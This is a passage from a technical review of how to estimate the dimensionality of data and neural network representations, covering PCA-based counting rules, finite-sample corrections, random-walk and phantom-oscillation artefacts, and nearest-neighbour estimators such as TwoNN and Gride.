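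*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) shows that the entropy-based count and the participation ratio belong to one family of measures, which differ in how heavily they weight large eigenvalues. The most extreme member divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue and ignores how the remaining variance is distributed. For 30 personality scores from 617,180 Americans, the entropy-based count was 17.47, the participation ratio 10.78 and the extreme measure 4.44. Del Giudice recommends the entropy-based count for general use and the participation ratio when a cautious, lower figure is preferable.

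None of these numbers is an intrinsic dimension. A solid ellipsoid has intrinsic dimension 3 no matter how it is stretched, but its effective dimension can be 2 or 1.5. Del Giudice warns that an effective dimension of 2 does not mean that the points lie near a flat disc.

The names are also used inconsistently. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio. Even the entropy-based version is ambiguous, because Roy and Vetterli define it on the singular values of any matrix. It measures how the variance is distributed only when computed from the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. The singular values of the data matrix are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, which are more even and give a higher result.

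### A smooth spectrum and one with a gap

Different rules can give very different results for the same eigenvalues. Suppose there are 1,000 eigenvalues proportional to $1/i$, scaled so that the first is 1. Their sum is 7.485. The first 473 add up to just over 90% of this, so the component count at 90% is 473. The squares of all 1,000 add up to 1.644, so the participation ratio is $7.485^2/1.644 \approx 34$.

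For comparison, a second spectrum has four eigenvalues of 1 and 996 of 0.00001. The table gives each rule's result for both spectra, ignoring sampling error.

| Rule | Eigenvalues falling as $1/i$ | Four large eigenvalues, then a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of variance | 224 | 4 |
| 90% of variance | 473 | 4 |
| 95% of variance | 688 | 4 |
| 99% of variance | 928 | 4 |
| Largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues | 1 | 4 |
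| Above 5% of the largest | 19 | 4 |
| Kaiser's rule | 133 | 4 |
| Above 70% of the average | 190 | 4 |
| Broken stick | 41 | 4 |
| Minka's rule, simplified, 10,000 points | about 165 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 34 | 4.02 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 180 | 4.13 |

With a clear gap, every rule gives 4. The rules agree partly because there are only four large eigenvalues. With ten, an 80% threshold would give 9, because nine explain 90% of the variance.

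The smooth spectrum has no natural stopping point, so the count can be anything from 1 to 928. The choice of threshold alone changes it by a factor of four. No part of this spectrum is flat, so the only model that fits exactly has 999 components, and the count from Minka's rule rises towards 999 as the data grow. With a million points, the simplified version of the rule keeps about 900. The effective rank is 180 when computed from the eigenvalues, but about 787 from the singular values of the data matrix.

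The component count also grows faster with the number of coordinates than the participation ratio does. If the same $1/i$ pattern continues to 4,096 eigenvalues, the count at 90% rises from 473 to about 1,680, while the participation ratio rises only from 34 to 48. This is because a long tail of tiny eigenvalues adds a lot to the count but little to the participation ratio. When models differ in width, differences in their component counts therefore partly reflect width.

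Many measured spectra look more like the smooth example. Li and Subramani's count of 2,051 components at 90% in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B would be impossible if a few dozen strong directions stood above a negligible remainder. It is even higher than the 1,680 that the $1/i$ pattern would give, though below the 3,687 of a perfectly even spread. Rules also disagree widely on other kinds of data:

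- In *An Informational Space Based Semantic Analysis for Scientific Texts* (2022), Kaiser's rule keeps 61 components, the broken stick 16, and the limit of 10 on the eigenvalue ratio 13.
- In *Optimizing PCA for Health and Care Research* (2025), Kaiser's rule keeps 8 components for a single population, an 80% threshold 4 and the scree test 1.

A component count on such data validly describes how the variance is spread, as long as the threshold is given with it. Reporting the count as the number of dimensions the data have is misleading. Giving the counts at several thresholds, or plotting the full cumulative variance curve, shows how much the count depends on the threshold.

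### Local PCA

PCA cannot flatten a curved set such as the Swiss roll, whichever counting rule is used, as Mendes-Santos, Turkeshi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Unsupervised learning universal critical behavior via the intrinsic dimension*. Local PCA avoids this problem by working on small neighbourhoods. For each of many points, it takes the $k$ nearest neighbours or all points within a set radius, runs the six steps on that neighbourhood alone, and counts the components. It then averages the counts.

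The method works because a small piece of a smooth manifold is nearly flat. If we halve the length of an arc of a circle, the variance along the arc falls to about a quarter, while the variance across it, which comes from the bend, falls to about a sixteenth. On a short enough arc, the second eigenvalue is therefore negligible and the count is 1, the circle's intrinsic dimension.

How short an arc must be to count as one-dimensional depends on the cutoff. For an arc covering a quarter of the circle, the second eigenvalue is about 4% of the first. Keeping eigenvalues above 5% of the largest gives one dimension, and keeping those above 1% gives two. For a tenth of the circle, the ratio is about 0.7% and both cutoffs give one. In very small neighbourhoods, noise becomes as large as the signal because it does not shrink with the neighbourhood.

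Binnie and colleagues tested this sensitivity on datasets of known dimension with 5,000 points each, using neighbourhoods of 80 points. The table gives average results for four of the rules.

| Dataset | True dimension | Coordinates | Above 5% of the largest | Kaiser | Broken stick | Minka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Paraboloid | 3 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
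| Curved set | 6 | 36 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Curved set | 12 | 72 | 23.3 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Flat set | 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 16.6 |

The 5% rule did better than most, but its estimates for both larger curved sets were nearly twice the true dimension. The benchmarks fail on evenly spread data, as the results for the flat set show. Kaiser's rule found about half of its dimensions, as expected if chance decides which eigenvalues lie above the average. The broken-stick rule found almost no structure because each of 20 equal directions holds only 5% of the total, below the 18% expected for the largest of 20 pieces of a randomly broken stick.

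Adjusting the cutoff can correct any single result. On the six-dimensional curved set, the survey varied $\alpha$ in the 5% rule and the corresponding parameter of another rule. Each rule gave the correct answer of 6 only within a narrow range of values. The software sets both parameters to 0.05 by default, and at that value the two rules gave very different estimates. Local PCA also seemed to give the correct dimension on nearly every benchmark, but Binnie and colleagues attribute this mainly to having tuned it against the known answers, which are not available for real data.

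The settings do not transfer well either. The ones that worked best for a ten-dimensional sphere gave an estimate of 7 for a six-dimensional sphere, and 10 once the researchers added a little noise. The same settings gave 10 even without noise for the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, which has dimension 6 and is represented with 16 coordinates.

Finally, local PCA cannot find more than $k$ dimensions from $k$ neighbours. With neighbourhoods of 80 points and the 5% rule, it estimated the dimension of a 70-dimensional cube as 54.8. Binnie and colleagues recommend comparing the estimate with $k$ to detect this problem, and advise against local PCA for very high-dimensional data, where a neighbourhood with enough points is no longer small.

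## Sampling error and spectra that look structured by chance

All the rules for counting components start from the eigenvalues of a sample, which differ from those of the underlying distribution. With too few points, the largest eigenvalues are too large and the smallest too small, so most counts are too low. Time series have a separate problem, because a few wave-shaped components can hold most of their variance even if the data wander at random through thousands of dimensions.

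### Too few points

The covariance matrix of $N$ points has at most $N-1$ non-zero eigenvalues, and the largest 90% of them always hold at least 90% of the variance. With 500 points, 450 components are therefore always enough to reach 90% of the variance. Li and Subramani's count of 2,051 for Llama-3.1-8B requires at least 2,279 points.

The participation ratio, the soft count computed from all the eigenvalues, also comes out too low, and a simple formula predicts by how much. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun and colleagues consider a table of activations with $P$ rows, one per input, and $Q$ columns, one per unit (a neuron, or one coordinate of a hidden state). They treat the rows and columns as random draws from a much larger table. On average,

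$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}.$$

The $1/P$ term comes from comparing points with themselves. If all the vectors have length 1, the inverse of the participation ratio is the average squared inner product over all pairs of points. For two independent points, the squared inner product is on average the inverse of the true participation ratio. For a point paired with itself, it is 1, and these self-pairs make up $1/P$ of all pairs. With few points, the self-pairs contribute most of the average. Sampling only some of the units adds a $1/Q$ term in the same way.

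In a language model we can record every unit, so the $1/Q$ term disappears. Suppose the true participation ratio is 200. With 100 inputs, the formula gives $1/(0.01 + 0.005) \approx 67$. With 500 inputs it gives 143, and with 5,000 it gives 192. Getting within 1% of the true value takes about 20,000 inputs. Two papers could therefore report values for the same layer that differ by about a factor of two only because one used 100 inputs and the other used 500. Small samples also shrink real differences between layers. With 100 inputs, layers with true values of 50 and 200 would have estimates of 33 and 67.

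The formula assumes that $P$, $Q$ and the true value are all large, that the inputs are independent draws, and that all rows have similar lengths, as do all columns. If the row lengths vary, $P$ has to be multiplied by

$$\psi = \frac{(\text{mean squared length})^2}{\text{mean of (squared length)}^2},$$

which is roughly the fraction of inputs that matter. For example, if a tenth of the vectors are three times as long as the rest, $\psi$ is 0.36. In that case 500 inputs count as only 180, and the measured value for a true 200 falls from 143 to about 95.

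### Correcting the participation ratio

We could estimate the true value by subtracting $1/P$ from the inverse of the measured value and inverting the result. This works poorly when the measured value is close to $P$, because a small error in it then changes the estimate a lot. With 100 inputs, a measured value of 95 gives an estimate of 1,900, and 96 gives 2,400.

Chun and colleagues instead leave out the self-pairs. They estimate the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio by averaging products of four table entries, using only products whose row indices are all different and whose column indices are all different. Because different inputs are independent, both estimates are unbiased at any sample size. Centring the data brings in products that involve up to four inputs, so the method needs at least four.

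Computing such averages directly would be slow, so the software sums over all combinations and then subtracts those in which an index repeats. For two indices, this is

$$\sum_{i\ne j} r_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} r_{ij} - \sum_i r_{ii}.$$

A small error remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is slightly biased. This error is usually much smaller than the one the method removes.

On synthetic data with a true value of 50 and some added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. The true value is unknown for brain recordings from mice, macaques and people looking at natural images, so the researchers checked whether the estimate changed when they discarded some of the data. The uncorrected estimate depended on the number of inputs and units, while the corrected one hardly changed. Correcting only for inputs removed only the dependence on inputs.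 This test shows only that the estimate is stable, and the evidence that it is accurate comes from the synthetic data.

The Llama 3 test used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and took the hidden state at each sentence's last token. All 4,096 coordinates were available, so correcting for units made almost no difference, and correcting for inputs alone worked as well as the full method. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimate was much too low in every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards, as expected from the formula, in which a higher true dimension always gives a higher measured one. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers.

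Brain recordings are noisy as well as small. If researchers show the same inputs twice, they can multiply entries from the first run by entries from the second, which averages out noise that is independent between runs but not slow drift that affects both.

### The spectrum of pure noise

The error in a component count depends on the whole spectrum, but for pure noise we can calculate it. Suppose there are $D$ independent coordinates with variance 1, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. In 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out what a sample gives instead. If $N$ and $D$ are both large, the non-zero eigenvalues spread out between

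$$\left(1-\sqrt{D/N}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{D/N}\right)^2.$$

The table shows what this does to noise with 1,000 coordinates.

| Points | Largest eigenvalue | Components for 90% of the variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.3 | 83 | 91 |
| 500 | 5.8 | 332 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 510 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 828 | 909 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 882 | 990 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 900 | 1,000 |

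When 1,000 points are drawn from a distribution that fills 1,000 dimensions evenly, the eigenvalues fall smoothly from 4 to almost 0, and the top half of the components holds 90% of the variance. A reader who saw only this scree plot might conclude that the data occupy about 500 dimensions.

The upper edge of the range is a natural cutoff, since noise alone almost never produces an eigenvalue far above it. For a square table, Gavish and Donoho locate the elbow at this edge. But a real direction can be too weak to produce an eigenvalue that stands out above the edge. With 1,000 points and 1,000 coordinates, this happens when the direction has less than twice the variance of the noise.

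The formula fits hidden states poorly because their coordinates have very different variances and some have extreme values. Those features alone can push eigenvalues above the upper edge it predicts.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test builds the noise spectrum from the data themselves. In psychology, the closely related method of comparing eigenvalues with those of random data is called parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965. The permutation version has four steps:

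1. Run PCA on the data and record the eigenvalues.
2. Shuffle the values within each coordinate, separately for every coordinate. This keeps each coordinate's variance and extreme values but destroys the correlations between coordinates.
3. Run PCA on the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Keep the leading components as long as the $k$-th eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the $k$-th eigenvalues from the shuffled data.

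The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for analysing neural activity, notes that the smallest possible p-value with $S$ shuffles is $1/(S+1)$. With 50 shuffles, the p-value cannot be below about 0.02.

Permutation tests correct the main fault of Kaiser's rule, which is that it keeps about half of the components of pure noise. They also work when a single coordinate has rare, extreme values. Shuffling leaves that coordinate's variance unchanged, so the shuffled data have the same dominant eigenvalue, which therefore does not count as evidence of correlation between coordinates.

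However, the result is still not the number of dimensions in the data. As the sample grows, the shuffled eigenvalues approach the variances of the individual coordinates. If those variances are all equal, the test becomes Kaiser's rule. With a large enough sample, it would then keep 133 components for the smooth spectrum in the previous section, where 1,000 eigenvalues fall as $1/i$, even though the data also vary along the other 867.

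The choice of what to shuffle also matters, because each kind of shuffle destroys different structure. *Stable Neural Population Dynamics in the Regression Subspace*, a study of monkey neurons, used three kinds, each repeated 1,000 times. One shuffled neurons at each moment, another shuffled moments within each neuron, and the third did both. Beating one of these shuffles is little evidence that a result would beat the others.

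Shuffling is especially misleading for points that come in a sequence. If each state resembles the one before it, the coordinates can be strongly correlated over the sample by chance. Shuffling each coordinate over time removes this resemblance along with any real relationship between coordinates, so even a random process easily passes the test for structure.

### Why random walks look simple

A random walk is the simplest such process. Each position is the previous position plus an independent random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that PCA makes such a walk look low-dimensional and orderly.

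In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. If each step has length 1, the inner product of the positions at steps $s$ and $t$ is therefore the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. PCA depends only on these inner products, so it gives nearly the same result for every walk. In a long walk, the $k$-th component holds a share

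$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. Six components pass a 90% threshold, and the participation ratio is exactly 2.5 in the limit. Yet a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions moves in a practically new direction at every step. Taking more steps does not help, because the shares do not depend on the number of steps. The correction of Chun and colleagues does not apply either, since it requires independent points.

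The positions along the components also look orderly. At step $t$ of $n$, the position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, although the walk itself does not oscillate. The position along the first component moves steadily from one side to the other, while the position along the second goes out and comes back. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Other pairs of components trace more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves, which appear when two waves are plotted against each other. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched these predictions.

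The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite variance, as long as the steps can point in many more directions than there are steps. Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the last, does not change the result over a long walk. A constant drift adds a strong first component, and the other components behave as before. A force that pulls the walk back towards a centre eventually flattens the spectrum.

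### Phantom oscillations

Shinn (2023) described the same effect in neuroscience, in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Smooth signals produce wave-shaped components even if the data contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain that slowly changing signals have most of their variance in slow waves, so PCA finds those waves first. Smoothness in space has the same effect, which is why PCA on natural images returns wave patterns.

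Small differences in timing can also create extra components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, with strengths $a_i$. The data then have a linear dimension of 1. If neuron $i$ responds slightly early or late, by $\tau_i$, its activity is

$$a_i\, z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t) + \dots$$

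PCA now finds a second component shaped like the slope of the signal, and a third shaped like the slope of that slope. This kind of smoothness therefore raises the component count by making one signal look like several, whereas a random walk lowers the count.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies account for more variance. The researchers trained a network on nuclear physics data and examined its embeddings of proton numbers. The first two components separated even numbers from odd ones. This pattern flips with each added proton, so smoothness cannot explain it.

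Waves in the principal components can also reflect real structure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives Lissajous curves from word co-occurrence statistics and finds them in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. In language models, a linear readout of the leading components can recover the year of a historical event. The order of the years is real, and PCA represents it as waves. The year alone determines a point's position along such a curve, so the waves are not separate features.

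### Plots of training and reasoning

Researchers often apply PCA to a network's weights during training and plot the path along the first two components. According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a 2016 paper did this and found oscillations that its author could not easily explain.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested how closely real training resembles a random walk. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps, and recorded the weights over 1,500 consecutive steps at the start, middle and end. Each component's share of the variance was close to that of a random walk, except that the first component's share was larger, especially at the end, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. The network reached 71% accuracy, so successful training, like a random walk, can produce a curved path with most of its variance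 in two components.

The turning points of such curves are easy to misread. On a parabola, the second component reverses halfway through, which can look like a change of phase. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* describes similar plots of activations across layers, which people had read as one behaviour that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. A random walk produces the same picture. A commenter on the post cautions that turning points can also line up with real stages of development. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats one turning point as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the model's loss on unfamiliar data, shows the same trend.

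The same caution applies to the hidden states of a model as it reasons. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) plots 513 successive states of a model working on a maze, and the plotted components explain 77.0% of the variance. The first two components of a random walk would explain 76%, so this share is not evidence that the process is low-dimensional. The researchers use PCA only for display. To support their claim that the model keeps moving between two regions with different predictions, they checked its predictions at the original, unprojected states.

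A better comparison is a random walk matched to the data. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on compressing tokens in language models, built such walks by keeping the sizes of the steps, shuffling their order and giving each a random direction. For models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed 82% to 89% as many components as their matched walks to explain 99% of the variance, so most of the apparent low dimensionality came from adding up steps. The largest model's path spanned more dimensions than its matched walk, so a random walk does not fully explain that path.

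Circular shifts are another option for data that fluctuate without drifting. *CANNs* shifts each unit's activity by its own random amount of time and moves whatever runs off the end back to the start. Each unit's activity stays as smooth as before, but the units' activity is no longer aligned in time. The method works less well for drifting data because it creates a jump where the end meets the start.

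We can also run PCA on the steps between successive states. For the 1,000-step random walk in 10,000 dimensions, six components capture 90% of the variance in the positions, but capturing 90% in the steps takes about 830. However, taking differences amplifies any noise that is independent from one state to the next.

Pooling many separate trajectories weakens the random-walk effect. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) pooled about 9,800 reasoning traces with about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps, or around four per trace. Forty components explained about 50% of the variance, which the paper interprets as concentration in a lower-dimensional subspace. A single random walk would have about 98% of its variance in 40 components, so the random-walk effect does not explain this result. But the smooth $1/i$ spectrum, which has no natural cutoff, would also put 52% of the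 variance in the first 40 of 2,048 directions.

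## Estimating dimension from distances between neighbours

Like local PCA, neighbour-distance estimators work in small regions, where a curved set is nearly flat. They measure how quickly the number of points grows with distance, whereas local PCA counts components.

### How the number of neighbours grows

Pick one data point and count the others within distance $r$. Doubling $r$ multiplies the count by $2^d$ on a set of dimension $d$, just as halving the side of the boxes multiplies the number needed to cover the set. If $\rho$ is the density of points in that region, the expected count is

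$$N(r) \approx \rho\, V_d\, r^d,$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. We don't know $\rho$, but it cancels when we divide the counts at two radii:

$$d \approx \frac{\ln N(r_2) - \ln N(r_1)}{\ln r_2 - \ln r_1}.$$

For example, 12 neighbours within 0.5 and 96 within 1 give $\ln 8/\ln 2 = 3$.

Only distances enter the formula, so the number of recorded coordinates should not matter. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, checked this by placing a five-dimensional sphere in spaces of 6 to 50 dimensions. The estimates from all eight methods they tested stayed the same. The estimates do depend on the set being nearly flat, and its density nearly constant, within the larger radius.

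### Correlation dimension

A single point has few close neighbours, so it makes sense to pool the counts over all points. Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia did this in 1983 for chaotic systems. Let $C(\epsilon)$ be the share of all pairs of points that are closer than $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, $C(\epsilon)$ grows as $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the correlation dimension, so $d$ is the slope of $\ln C$ against $\ln \epsilon$.

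Suppose that 1,000 points have 5,000 pairs closer than 0.1 and 160 pairs closer than 0.05. The slope is $\ln(5{,}000/160)/\ln 2 \approx 5.0$. Pairing each point with itself would make the estimate too low. Counting each pair in both orders and adding the 1,000 self-pairs gives counts of 11,000 and 1,320, and the slope falls to 3.1.

The estimate also depends on sample size. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle argued in 1992 that $N$ points cannot yield a correlation dimension above $2\ln N/\ln(\mathrm{diameter}/\epsilon)$, because in higher dimensions no pair would be closer than $\epsilon$. With 1,000 points and $\epsilon$ a tenth of the diameter, the limit is 6. Binnie and colleagues object that this assumes the number of pairs within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$ all the way up to the diameter, which is generally false. The limit is therefore a rough guide.

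### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel used the distances to a fixed number $k$ of neighbours instead of counts. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be these distances for one point, in increasing order. If the density is constant, the $k-1$ closer neighbours are random points in a ball of radius $r_k$. The chance that one of them lies within $r$ is the share of the volume, $(r/r_k)^d$, so its distance has probability density $d\,r^{d-1}/r_k^d$. The log-likelihood of all $k-1$ distances is

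$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left[\ln d + (d-1)\ln r_j - d\ln r_k\right].$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

If a point's five nearest neighbours are at distances 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking natural logarithms gives 0.511, 0.223, 0.105 and 0.051. Their average is 0.223, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal of that average, about 4.5.

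The estimate from a single point is noisy. Dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes the bias, but the variance is then about $d^2/(k-3)$, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 for a true dimension of 10 and 20 neighbours. We therefore have to combine many points. The plain average of the uncorrected estimates is too high by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, which is 33% for five neighbours and 6% for twenty. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani recommended averaging the logarithms over all points and inverting once at the end. Binnie and colleagues found that this greatly improved the results for small neighbourhoods.

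Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier but also enlarges the region that has to be flat. On 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux saw the estimate fall as they raised the number of neighbours from 5 to 750. It was most stable between 20 and 50 neighbours.

### TwoNN

Elena Facco and colleagues reduced the region to a minimum in 2017. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ of the distances to the second and first neighbours. The first neighbour is a random point in the ball that reaches out to the second. The ratio exceeds $\mu$ if the first neighbour is within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre, and the chance of that is

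$$\frac{\rho V_d (r_2/\mu)^d}{\rho V_d r_2^d} = \mu^{-d}.$$

The density cancels, so the ratios have the distribution

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \mu \ge 1,$$

in dense and sparse regions alike. We can therefore pool the ratios from the whole dataset. The density has to be constant only out to each point's second neighbour.

Rearranging gives $-\ln(1-F(\mu)) = d\ln\mu$. TwoNN sorts the observed ratios to estimate $F$, plots the left side against $\ln\mu$, and fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope estimates the dimension $d$. The largest ratios are the noisiest, so Facco and colleagues recommended leaving them out of the fit.

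The median ratio gives a quick version that we can work out by hand. Half of the ratios lie below the median, so $\mu^{-d} = 1/2$ there and

$$d = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(\text{median }\mu)}.$$

A median ratio of 1.10 between the distances to the second and first neighbours gives a dimension of 7.3, and a median of 1.035 gives 20.1. For a true dimension of 200, the median is 1.0035, so the second neighbour is typically only 0.35% farther away than the first. Small errors in the median then have large effects on the estimate. Raising the median by 0.001 lowers an estimate of 7.3 to 7.2, but it lowers an estimate of 200 to about 154.

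Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives the same formula for a single observed ratio, but a single ratio is nearly useless as an estimate. If the true dimension is 7, a tenth of the points give estimates above 46 and another tenth give estimates below 2.1. The random error becomes small with many points. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) reports a measured relative standard deviation of $1.2/\sqrt{N}$, or 1.2% for 10,000 points. The systematic errors described below are often far larger, so a narrow error bar on a TwoNN estimate does not show that the estimate is accurate.

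### Gride

TwoNN is sensitive to noise because it uses the smallest distances in the data. Francesco Denti and colleagues generalised it in 2022 to any two neighbours, the $n_1$-th and $n_2$-th nearest, and called the method Gride. Around each point, the ball reaching the nearer neighbour fills a share $(r_{n_1}/r_{n_2})^d$ of the volume of the ball reaching the farther one, and this share averages $n_1/n_2$. For the first and second neighbours, which is the TwoNN case, the share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the 32nd and 64th neighbours, it stays close to one half, so the ratio of the distances stays close to $2^{1/d}$.

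Gride chooses the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable, which generally takes a numerical search. The estimate has a simple formula for consecutive neighbours, because the ratio $r_{n+1}/r_n$ then follows the TwoNN distribution with $nd$ in place of $d$. Because Gride uses larger distances, it needs the set to be flat and the density to be constant over a larger region.

### Checking the estimate at several scales

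Noise and curvature affect different distances, so an estimate at a single scale cannot show whether either has distorted it. We can check by repeating TwoNN on random subsamples of half the points, a quarter, an eighth and so on. With fewer points, neighbours are farther apart. We plot the estimates against the typical neighbour distance and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate hardly changes. With Gride, we can keep all the points and use the distances to neighbours 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 4 and 8.

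*Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* shows why this is necessary. Its test data are points from a five-dimensional cube of side 1, placed in a 100-dimensional space with noise added to each coordinate. The table compares the estimates with the distances between neighbours, which follow from the volume formula if the cube's edges are ignored.

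| Noise per coordinate | Distance that noise puts between two points | Estimate from 100 points (neighbours about 0.29 apart) | Estimate from 100,000 points (neighbours about 0.07 apart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.03 | 4.42 | 5.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 5.33 | 19.26 |

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ coordinates adds about $2\sigma^2 D$ to every squared distance, which is 0.02 in the second row. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are truly 0.07 and 0.08 away. Their ratio is 1.14, which corresponds to a dimension of 5.2. Adding 0.02 to both squared distances makes the distances 0.158 and 0.162, so the ratio falls to 1.03 and the dimension rises to about 24. The noise pushes all the ratios towards 1, so TwoNN gives a higher dimension.

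More data therefore made the estimate much worse. The estimate of 5.33 from 100 points is close to the truth only because two errors cancel. The small sample lowers the estimate, as the 4.42 in the first row shows, and the noise raises it.

The same paper fits the curve $d + C_1N^{-1/d} + B_2N^{2/d}$ to the estimates at all sample sizes. The second term is the error from the cube's edges, which shrinks as neighbours get closer, and the third is the error from noise, which grows. The fitted dimension was 4.98 for the weaker noise and 5.94 for the stronger noise, where the curve fitted poorly.

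A plateau in the estimate is weaker evidence in high dimensions. Neighbour distances shrink as $N^{-1/d}$, so doubling them means cutting the number of points by a factor of 32 if the dimension is 5, but by a factor of about a million if it is 20. Going from 10,000 points to 1,000 in 20 dimensions increases the distances by only 12%. The estimate can easily stay flat over such a narrow range even if it would be quite different at other scales.

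### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree connects all the points with the shortest possible total length of line segments, without forming loops. Among $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, neighbours are roughly $N^{-1/d}$ apart, and the tree has $N-1$ segments, so its length grows as

$$L \propto N \cdot N^{-1/d} = N^{(d-1)/d}.$$

To estimate the dimension, we build trees on subsamples of increasing size and find the slope $m$ of $\ln L$ against $\ln N$. The estimate is $d = 1/(1-m)$. Quadrupling the points on a surface doubles the length of the tree, which gives a slope of 1/2 and a dimension of 2. On a curve, the length stops growing once the tree follows the curve, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1.

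Persistent homology leads to the same estimator. It grows a ball around every point and records the ball sizes at which separate clusters merge. The lengths of the tree's segments determine these sizes.

High dimensions are hard to estimate here too, because the slope is then close to 1 and a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. For a 20-dimensional set, the slope should be 0.95. Overestimating it by 0.01 gives a dimension of 25, and underestimating it by 0.01 gives 16.7. For a 70-dimensional set, overestimating the slope by 0.01 gives 233, and a slightly larger overestimate gives a negative dimension.

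### Why estimates are too low in high dimensions

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on 5,000 points drawn evenly from solid balls of known dimension. Both estimates were too low, and the error grew with the dimension. The number of coordinates used to record the points made little difference.

The size of the error depends on the shape the points are drawn from. On 2,500 points from a ten-dimensional sphere, TwoNN gives 9.4 and the maximum-likelihood estimator 9.3. Binnie and colleagues found that, on 2,500 points from a cube, the spanning-tree estimator gave 9.2 for 10 dimensions, 18.5 for 24 and 40.3 for 70.

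One reason is that neighbours in high dimensions are far apart. In a two-dimensional disc with 5,000 points, the point nearest the centre is typically about 1% of the way to the edge. In a 50-dimensional ball, it is $5{,}000^{-1/50} \approx 84\%$ of the way. The formulas assume a small patch of constant density, but here the patch spans most of the ball's radius.

The edges of the set also affect the estimate. In a ten-dimensional ball, 35% of the volume lies within 90% of the radius from the centre, but in a 70-dimensional ball only 0.06% does, so almost every point is close to the edge. As we widen the search around such a point, part of the search region is outside the set, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than $r^d$ and the estimate falls.

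Binnie and colleagues advise against correcting for this with a fixed factor. A sphere has no edge, and many estimators give too high a dimension on the sets of rotations of $n$-dimensional space. Correlation dimension is accurate on those sets, so a correction would make its estimates there less accurate.

### Evenly spaced points

All of these formulas except the spanning tree's assume that the points are independent random draws. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve, and TwoNN's estimate diverged as they added points. Each point has one neighbour on either side at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula divides by zero.

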